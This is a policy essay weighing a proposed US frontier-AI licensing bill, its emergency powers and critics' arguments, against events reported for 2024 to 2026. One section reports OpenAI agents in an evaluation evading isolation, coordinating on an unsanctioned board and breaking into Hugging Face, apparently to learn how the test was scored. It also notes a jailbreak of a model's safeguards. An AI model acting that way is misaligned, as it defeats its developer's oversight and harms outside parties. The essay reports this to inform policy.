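Eleven weeks after CAIP launched the bill, the Supreme Court changed the law on agencies again. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (June 2024), it ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court said Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, and judges then check whether the agency has stayed within its limits.

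The major questions doctrine and Loper Bright, the decision that ended Chevron deference, both affect how much of a law's scope Congress can leave to officials. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, addressed both and observed that industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced models. RAAIA defined its tiers in the statute and expressly let the Administration update them. That suits Loper Bright fairly well, whereas an agency trying to stretch an old statute to cover AI would be in a much weaker position.

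The Court later upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), rejecting the claim that Congress had handed over too much of its own power. RAAIA's aim of reducing major security risks would probably be clear enough to pass the same test. But in Learning Resources v. Trump (February 2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate foreign transactions in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a clear statement from Congress. That suggests the instruction to interpret RAAIA broadly would have added little to the powers it listed. Permits were among those powers, so they would have been fairly safe from this kind of challenge, and Chilson had the weaker case on them.

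### Severability

When judges find part of a statute unconstitutional, they usually strike that part and keep the rest, as long as the rest still works and Congress would have wanted it. Section 21 of RAAIA would have kept the rest unless doing so made it harder to reduce major security risks. If striking a part would make the Act ineffective, courts were supposed to amend that part instead.

Matt Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was "too scary to follow the constitution". The text does not support that reading, because it allowed amendments only "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Zvi pointed out that the exception even made the clause weaker than usual, since it gave judges a reason to strike down more of the Act.

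Zvi also defended the instruction to amend by citing the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Affordable Care Act. The Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance because the penalty for not doing so counted as a tax. If the justices had decided that it was not a tax, Zvi would have liked them to turn it into one, on Congress's instructions. He probably misunderstood the law, as he admitted he might have. Judges sometimes save a statute by interpreting an ambiguous phrase narrowly, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to write new text, because that is Congress's job. Courts would most likely have ignored the instruction.

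The exception might have done CAIP more harm. If a court had struck down the permit for model weights as a prior restraint, a developer could have argued that the court should strike down the remaining permits too, because they would only drive AI research abroad, where it would be less safe. Judges would then have had to decide a question of AI policy to rule on severability.

### Emergency powers

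Section 16 would have let the President declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related threat to national security. Only Congress could have extended it. The government could then have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or halted frontier AI work altogether. It could also have taken any other step within the statutory scheme that the Administrator considered necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson called these powers "dictatorial" and said they included destroying hardware and software, removing people from buildings, and using the FBI and federal marshals.

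Chilson also wrote that the Administrator could have shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without the President. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would have lapsed after two months unless the President approved. Zvi's summary covers only the President's declaration, so it can't show which of them is right. Green-Lowe probably knew the bill's terms, but even two months is a long time for one appointee to be able to close an industry.

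The one-year limit was strict compared with existing emergency law. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a President declare an emergency and renew it every year without asking Congress. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. But section 16 gave the President a very wide choice of measures, and a moratorium would have stopped companies that had done nothing wrong.

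Zvi defended these powers because he saw no sensible alternative. He argued that it would be absurd for a President who believes an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe to wait for Congress to pass a law. He thought the government already had the power to stop such a system in practice, and preferred to have it written down. He disliked states of emergency, and accepted that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create an emergency so that it can. One of his readers wondered whether officials would fire missiles into Google's data centres and argue about the law afterwards.

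A president can have the practical power to do something without the legal authority to do it. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952) that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized him to do so. Section 16 of the Act would have provided authorization from Congress for the powers it describes.

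Brian Chau and Perry Metzger do not appear to have commented on these clauses either, but the Alliance for the Future published an essay disputing the idea that AI could suddenly improve itself without limit, on the grounds that research progress is continuous and slowly diminishing. If that were right, Congress would usually have time to respond to a new danger, and the case for emergency powers would be weaker. Some case would remain, because steady progress can still produce a model with hacking abilities that nobody has prepared for.

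### Executive action in 2026

The government turned out not to need a new law to take a frontier model off the market. Three months after the bill's launch, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had looked for powers a President could use without new legislation. Among the most promising were export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. But they thought a full licensing system would almost certainly require a new law.

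On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. It stated that the relevant section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

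Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. He ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. *Check Before Launch*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, says the directive in effect suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide and did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety testing.

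OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to hold back the wider release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but kept it secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* objected that developers could not tell which models the framework covered, and suggested publishing the threshold for review while keeping the tests classified. ARI said the government was "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria.

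The strongest evidence for the risk of abuse comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The government then restricted Anthropic's best models. The think tank accepted that the restrictions might have been legitimate, but secrecy made that hard for outsiders to judge. It also warned of two hypothetical abuses, in which a President gives one political party early access to a new model or holds back a rival of a company his family has invested in.

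These events support Zvi's prediction that a President who sees a dangerous model will find some way to stop it. They also support Chilson's fear that officials would act on thin evidence. But rejecting RAAIA did not prevent that, and the law the government used instead, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has fewer safeguards in some respects. It exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, and it leaves a company fewer grounds to challenge them than RAAIA would have. RAAIA's emergency powers also had an expiry date, though they reached much further than two models from one company.

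By 2026 even critics of the administration wanted some emergency power. The Center for American Progress proposed a temporary one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. ARI would let the government step in when existing standards can't keep up with an imminent threat, subject to prompt judicial review. The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The Center for AI Policy had kept emergency powers in its 2025 revision but added compensation for innocent parties, which would make a needless shutdown more expensive for the government.

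Prompt judicial review is probably the most valuable of these safeguards. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs about a year after he began imposing them. On that timeline, a one-year moratorium on frontier AI could end before the Court decided whether it was legal.

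## Whether the risk justified such a law

CAIP and AFTF disagreed first about how dangerous advanced AI is, and then about the bill's clauses. Permits, strict liability and emergency powers are heavy measures that make sense only if advanced AI could cause a disaster that existing law would not prevent.

### The case for acting in advance

Jason Green-Lowe argued for legislation many times in 2024 and 2025. His argument comes down to four premises:

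- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. CAIP worried most about biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual loss of human control over society.
- AI companies lack the incentive to prevent one, because investors and rivals push them to release new products quickly.
- Voluntary commitments won't fix this, since one reckless company is enough. Green-Lowe's example was OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, he wrote, broke the promise at no financial cost.
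- Government needs its powers ready beforehand. Officials who decided tomorrow to halt AI development would not know who owned the chips or which models counted as advanced, and he thought they would need at least several months to find out.

These premises support an office that gathers information and can intervene. Green-Lowe described the draft in roughly those terms in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, a May 2024 statement from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) that did not mention permits. A permit system needs the further premise that officials can judge in advance which systems are dangerous. This is harder to defend because developers often can't judge that themselves. CAIP could reply that a company unable to show that its system is safe should not build it. That rule is reasonable if a mistake might kill millions, but otherwise it would be very expensive.

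### The case against

Chau assessed the danger in *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay probably written in mid-2024, judging by its place in AFTF's list of research. Some people fear that AI will speed up AI research so much that AI improves almost without limit within weeks, and they think even a 0.01% chance of this is worth worrying about. Chau replied that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, where useful discoveries become harder to find. He thought this alone put the probability far below 0.01%.

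Chau called the belief that AI is exempt from this pattern "AI monotheism". In the soft form of this belief, AI gives human researchers better tools, but microscopes and particle accelerators did that for their fields too. In the hard form, AI does the research by itself. Chau saw no evidence that this was close, since the best systems at the time struggled to automate cosmetic changes to software. He added that companies also spend their earnings on improving themselves, yet none grows forever.

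Chau had made a related case on the CSPI podcast in March 2024, before CAIP launched its bill. According to CSPI's notes, he explained why the alignment problem didn't worry him and warned that regulation could stop progress in AI as it had in nuclear power. In its policy brief, the Alliance for the Future also objected that many people wanted European-style controls before anyone knew how AI would develop or be used. Chau later cited an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could require up to 1,140 hours of work from a business.

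How much that matters depends on the size of the business. At $200 an hour, 1,140 hours cost $228,000. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the smallest that RAAIA covered, cost $1 million to $2 million in rented chips at 2024 prices, so the burden would have added more than a tenth. It would have added about 0.2% to a run costing $100 million. Chau's point is a good argument against the draft's low threshold, but it gives little reason to oppose rules that apply only to the largest developers.

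The nuclear comparison is also fairly weak, because American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules. But Chau was right to worry about a regulator's incentives. The public blames regulators for accidents but rarely notices when a reactor isn't built. RAAIA would have made this bias toward strictness worse, because it made rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

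### Do diminishing returns rule out a catastrophe?

Chau's figure of 0.01% doesn't follow from his evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without an exception. If a thousand research fields had all reached diminishing returns, the rule would put the chance that the next one won't at about 0.1%. Getting below 0.01% would take about 10,000 fields, all independent of one another and similar to AI in the relevant way. The two sides dispute that similarity, because AI, unlike a research tool such as a microscope, might design a better version of itself.

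Progress can also accelerate while returns diminish. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes k times as much research as the one before, so that returns diminish whenever k is above 1. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do in a month. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes nine and the one after that less than seven, so progress speeds up even though discoveries get harder to find. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

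The answer therefore depends on whether k is above or below 2. Chau wrote that the returns to self-improvement diminish "superexponentially", which would make k keep rising, but he gave no measurement. He also drew on the economist Robin Hanson's idea that tasks vary enormously in the computing power they require, and that AI becomes able to do them at a steady rate as computing power grows exponentially. But Hanson's distribution is bell-shaped, with most tasks near the middle, so the pace would rise until AI could do about half of all tasks and then fall.

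Researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously don't have a good measurement either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examined one thing that might slow such an explosion. Some improvements to AI software work well only in large training runs, so AI systems with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. He concluded that this effect is probably weak, but he was guessing at how AI companies measure their progress, and he asked them to publish the data.

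Even if Chau is right about runaway improvement, that removes only one of the three dangers that worried CAIP. A model that improves slowly can still become capable of helping someone make a pathogen. Slow progress gives the government more time to react, which helps if officials are watching and Congress uses the time. Green-Lowe complained in May 2024 that the Senate had held a year of "listening sessions" and produced no draft legislation.

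### OpenAI's pretraining record

Much better evidence on the pace of progress appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki's measure was log-perplexity, which is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token and averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score means better predictions.

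*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

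That is the opposite of a slow decline, though it may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposed a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. The numbers fit this fairly well. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining scores had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, but he doubted that it was.

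Broader measures of ability show no matching jump in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. It gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier speed-up in three of its four broader measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, which doesn't look like a self-reinforcing process.

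A one-off jump therefore explains the evidence at least as well as runaway improvement does. But this gives Chau's argument little support, because a series of such jumps is enough to keep progress from slowing. OpenAI's pretraining did stall for years, as Chau might have expected, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) kept its models improving until pretraining picked up again.

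Chau's evidence on automation is also out of date. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic said then that AI might begin to improve itself sooner than most institutions were prepared for, but that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. At the end of his essay, Chau advised readers to trust new evidence over his model, and this evidence should move him towards a higher probability.

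Faster progress strengthens CAIP's case for preparing early, but it gives less support to the specific triggers in the draft. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on pretraining would treat the two models the same. RAAIA's benchmark tests might have detected the difference, which is another reason to prefer them to its FLOP threshold.

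### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2024 Chau dismissed the fears behind AI regulation as "science fiction". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

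OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but InfoQ reported that about 700 of them found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

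The July break-in killed nobody and was far less serious than human extinction. But CAIP's opponents can no longer dismiss as fiction the risk that AI systems might get around their developer's controls and work together against an outside target. The Alliance for the Future praised President Trump's 2026 framework for dealing with "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones", and rogue agents are now among the real harms.

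It is less clear whether the incident supports RAAIA. A law that regulated only the release of models would not have covered it, since the agents were running inside OpenAI. RAAIA's permits for training models and possessing their weights would have applied, but they would have prevented the attack only if officials had spotted a weakness in the agents' isolation that OpenAI had missed. The attack also began during a test for dangerous abilities, a kind of test the draft would have required. More testing without strict rules on containment would have created more chances for the same accident.

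Liability is a better fit. RAAIA would have made OpenAI pay for the damage without proof of carelessness. OpenAI would presumably also have been responsible, as the user of its own model, under the rival bill that Chau drafted with Dean Ball and Van Lindberg, so the two approaches differ less here than in most cases. The incident is also a good reason for security standards, compulsory reporting and a legal right of access for outside investigators, none of which needs a permit system.

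### Would voluntary limits be enough?

AI companies have cooperated more than CAIP's premises imply. Pachocki published OpenAI's record even though it helped competitors. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released that company's equivalent in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan summarised Pachocki's plan as one in which companies would adopt common limits and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

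The plan has the weakness that Green-Lowe described, because each company would police itself and one holdout could ignore the limits. It would also be hard to check because, as Zvi noted, the scores depend on a model's training data and on how it divides text into tokens, which makes them difficult to compare between companies. Lorica adds Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would tempt companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

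The government also doesn't always know which models AI companies have built. Dave Kasten, whom Transformer quoted in June 2026, said Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government found out. Requiring developers to report powerful new models, even unreleased ones, would have prevented that delay. Later events have supported this part of CAIP's argument more than any other, but RAAIA's registration requirement would have been enough without the permits.

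Some company leaders now support legal requirements to guard against biological weapons. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter urging Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP had been the only organisation listed as endorsing a more modest bill on DNA screening two years earlier.

### Money and motives

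Chau also attacked the people behind AI regulation. In a 2024 article, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, quoted his warning about "highly organized, well-funded extremists" who would control personal technology "just because a few billionaires are kept up at night by science fiction". He did not name CAIP or its bill. He probably meant the donors AFTF listed in a post on California's SB 1047. That post linked the Center for AI Safety to Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

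CAIP belonged to the same movement but was not rich. In 2025 it needed at least $1.6 million or so a year for its ten staff, while Green-Lowe put Meta's 2024 lobbying spending at $24 million. He said eight donors and organisations had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was Moskovitz. He still hoped for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely funds. He did not name the donors who had given large sums in 2024, so some of CAIP's money may have come from the people Chau meant.

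"Well-funded" therefore fits the wider movement but fits CAIP poorly. We also can't determine whether the danger is real by looking at who provided the money. Chau's side was open to the same criticism, since the billionaires Charles and David Koch founded Americans for Prosperity, and the head of an AI hardware company sat on AFTF's board.

Far more money has since gone into the debate. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the accelerationist political fund Leading the Future and its pro-safety rival, Public First, both planned to spend money supporting the same Oklahoma congressman. Leading the Future's sister group also admitted to a set of fake accounts on X, including one that posed as a violent anti-AI activist, but described them as parody.

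### The two groups after 2024

CAIP lowered its ambitions within four months of the launch. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published on 24 July, acknowledged that the coming election left Congress little time and offered three short proposals on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, none of which involved a permit. CAIP returned to licensing in its 2025 revision, but the smaller plan fits the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in better than the original draft does.

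When Green-Lowe appealed for money in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. One reader thought about it overnight and gave $10,000. Another warned against funding a group that every major donor had rejected, arguing that such donors often know something they can't say in public. The appeal did not save CAIP in its existing form.

AFTF turned to preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. In a letter signed by Perry Metzger on 28 May, the Alliance for the Future (2025) asked Senate leaders to keep a House provision that would pause new state laws aimed specifically at AI. Metzger pointed to more than a thousand AI bills pending in the states and said the pause would give Congress time to write national standards. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

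Alliance for the Future (AFTF) responded with *After Reconciliation*, which called the vote a serious loss and argued that small developers would suffer most from conflicting state rules. AFTF also wrote that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research, so nobody should expect it for AI. The comparison is surprising because the federal government licenses both aircraft and reactors, and Chau, who has since left the group, had used nuclear power as his example of what regulation destroys.

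In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined safety rules with preemption of state laws. Obernolte, a California Republican, had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer, the draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors, whom frontier developers would have to hire. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Under the published text, companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would require it. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate deployment.

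The draft would give AFTF a limited version of the preemption it wanted, and CAIP something close to the audits in its 2025 revision. Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other safety groups opposed it anyway. Preemption would stop states from strengthening their own frontier safety laws, and Congress had yet to pass one. House Democrats signalled that they would fight the bill, partly to deny Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.
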